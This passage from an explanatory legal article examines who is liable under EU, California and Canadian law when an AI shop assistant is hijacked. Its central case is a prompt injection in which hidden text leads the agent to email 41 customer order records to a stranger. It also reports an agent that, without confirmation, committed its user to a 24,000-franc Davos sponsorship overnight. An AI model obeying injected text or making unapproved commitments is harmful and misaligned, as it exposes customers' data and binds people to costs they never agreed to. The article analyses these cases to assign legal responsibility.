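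Each member state must also write the directive into its own law, and not all are ready. Hausding (2026) announced a vote on the German law for 8 October in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Parliament passed it that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

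Austria is behind in passing its new product liability law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian business blog, reported on 4 December that consultation on the draft law had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped Nina more. It would have made it easier in some cases to prove that a company's fault had caused harm through AI. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

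*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued over this decision in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But nobody can sue for damages under the AI Act, so that reply doesn't answer the point about compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with another Socialist member, Brando Benifei, who discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain.

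### Negligence in the United States

Now suppose Nina lives in California. Under the state's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Nina would have to show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss.

Nina could fairly easily argue that the shop was careless if it had put no limits on `lookup_order` and `send_email`. If the clerk approved the email without reading it, the shop would normally be responsible for that too, because employers are responsible for their employees' carelessness at work. A software firm that built the assistant could also be liable for careless design. But American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so Nina might struggle to recover the stolen money from anyone.

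The claim against the model provider is the least certain. Nina has no dealings with the provider, and the provider would point out that the shop chose the tools and ran the calls. Nina could reply that the provider sold the model for use with such tools, knowing that hidden text could hijack it.

### "The AI did it"

Under a California law, AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to the model provider, the software firm and the shop.

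The law changes less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence when it examined the bill, and Nina would still have to prove every part of her case.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about the AI system. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So the shop can still blame the provider for a model that is easy to hijack, and the provider can blame the shop for an unrestricted email function. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow.

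The best-known attempt at such a defence comes from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could book a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

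In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The case concerned a false statement, not a tool call, and a small-claims decision from one province doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, the reasoning seems to extend to tool calls. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be responsible for an email its program sent. The decision gives little guidance on whether a model provider should pay, because it was about the company that deployed the chatbot.

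### Is the model a product, or an agent?

Under American product liability law, the provider could be liable without proof that it was careless in the ordinary sense. A claimant can argue that a product's design was defective or that it lacked an adequate warning. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and it is still unsettled whether they apply to a model that customers use through an API.

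One ruling suggests that they might. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of the case proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The court decided at a preliminary stage that the allegations could support a claim, and did not find either company liable. The case also concerned conversations and a death, so it differs greatly from one about an email containing order records.

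Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, so it might seem to suit AI agents. An employer is usually liable for what employees do within the scope of their work, but someone who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to the contractor usually isn't liable for what the contractor does. An employer can also escape liability if an employee abandons the job for their own purposes, which lawyers call a *frolic*.

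These rules are settled for people, but software isn't a legal person and can't pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view, the shop sent the email about Nina, just as it would have if the email had gone out through a faulty mailing list. Applying the rules for employees and contractors to a model is a proposal for how the law could develop.

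### What the documentation does in court

OpenAI could cite its 2023 advice on trusted tools and confirmation as evidence of care, since the advice described the danger and told developers how to reduce it. Nina's lawyers could cite the same advice as evidence that OpenAI foresaw the attack years before it happened. The advice would also hurt the shop's case, because the shop could hardly call the attack unforeseeable when its own supplier had described it.

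American law sometimes lets a manufacturer satisfy its duty to warn by informing an intermediary. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of prescription drugs, whose manufacturers can meet their duty to patients by adequately warning the doctor, and applies the comparison to lawyers and doctors who use AI. A model provider might try to extend it to application developers, for example where a shop's customers never see the provider's documentation and couldn't act on it if they did.

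But the warning would have to be adequate. OpenAI's main guide to function calling doesn't advise confirmation, so Nina's lawyers could argue that a developer following it received no effective warning.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a warning isn't a substitute for a reasonably safe design, so even a good warning doesn't always excuse a poor one. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Google's Python SDK doesn't pause for approval by default, but some of the providers' products do, and a claimant might cite those as evidence of a reasonable alternative.

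The provider could respond with a serious argument that a confirmation step probably wouldn't have prevented the leak, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The same evidence would weaken the case of a company whose main defence is that a person clicked Approve.

EU law is stricter about warnings. Under the product liability directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes mistakes that users make because they aren't concentrating. The directive's example is a machine operator, but a mistake by a tired clerk approving forty requests in a row is at least as predictable. These rules apply only to the kinds of damage that the directive covers.

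Publishing fewer warnings would probably do little to protect a provider from liability, because researchers have described prompt injection so widely that a claimant could prove foreseeability without using the provider's warnings as evidence.

### A proposal to judge each step of the interaction

In the same paper, from June 2026, Yao proposes that courts examine the log of what the user and the agent did, and find the step at which the agent departed from the task. Courts would ask four questions about the harmful step:

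1. Did the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a logical chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Was it high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

Yao's main example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay that, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

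The sponsorship was a way of getting into Davos, so it was logically connected to the goal. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to the contractor, so the user wouldn't automatically be liable. Whoever built or deployed the agent might be liable if they let it make financial commitments without a spending cap or confirmation.

If no such chain exists, Yao treats the agent as on a frolic. Emailing 41 order records to a stranger has nothing to do with answering a customer, so the clerk would not be responsible for it. The developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent stray from its task unchecked. The comparison with employees supports clearing the clerk, but not holding the developer liable. A human employee who goes on a frolic becomes liable, but software can't be, so Yao has to rely on product liability to hold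 the developer liable.

A developer would meet Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard by building in four features: confirmation before high-risk actions, clear information about uncertainty and sources, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that reveal any tampering. A court could check for these features without judging how a neural network works. The standard is more precise than asking whether an AI behaved reasonably, and developers would know what to build.

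Yao's scheme fits the shop less well. None of its four cases involves an outside attacker, and hidden text could lead to different legal results depending on what it asked for. Stealing records would count as a frolic, while falsely refunding the coffee machine could count as an ordinary method of dealing with a complaint. Yao also concentrates on dividing liability between the user and whoever built or deployed the agent, and mostly leaves open how to divide it between the shop and the model provider, which is the harder problem for function calling.

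Yao acknowledges the objection that the company most likely to be sued also controls the log, and could record too little or keep only what helps its case. Yao responds that courts should hold missing or altered records against the company that controlled them. This would discourage tampering, but it could be harsh on a small shop that just kept poor records. With function calling, the evidence is split between the provider's records and the shop's. A complete log would also contain customers' messages and order records, giving attackers another copy to steal.
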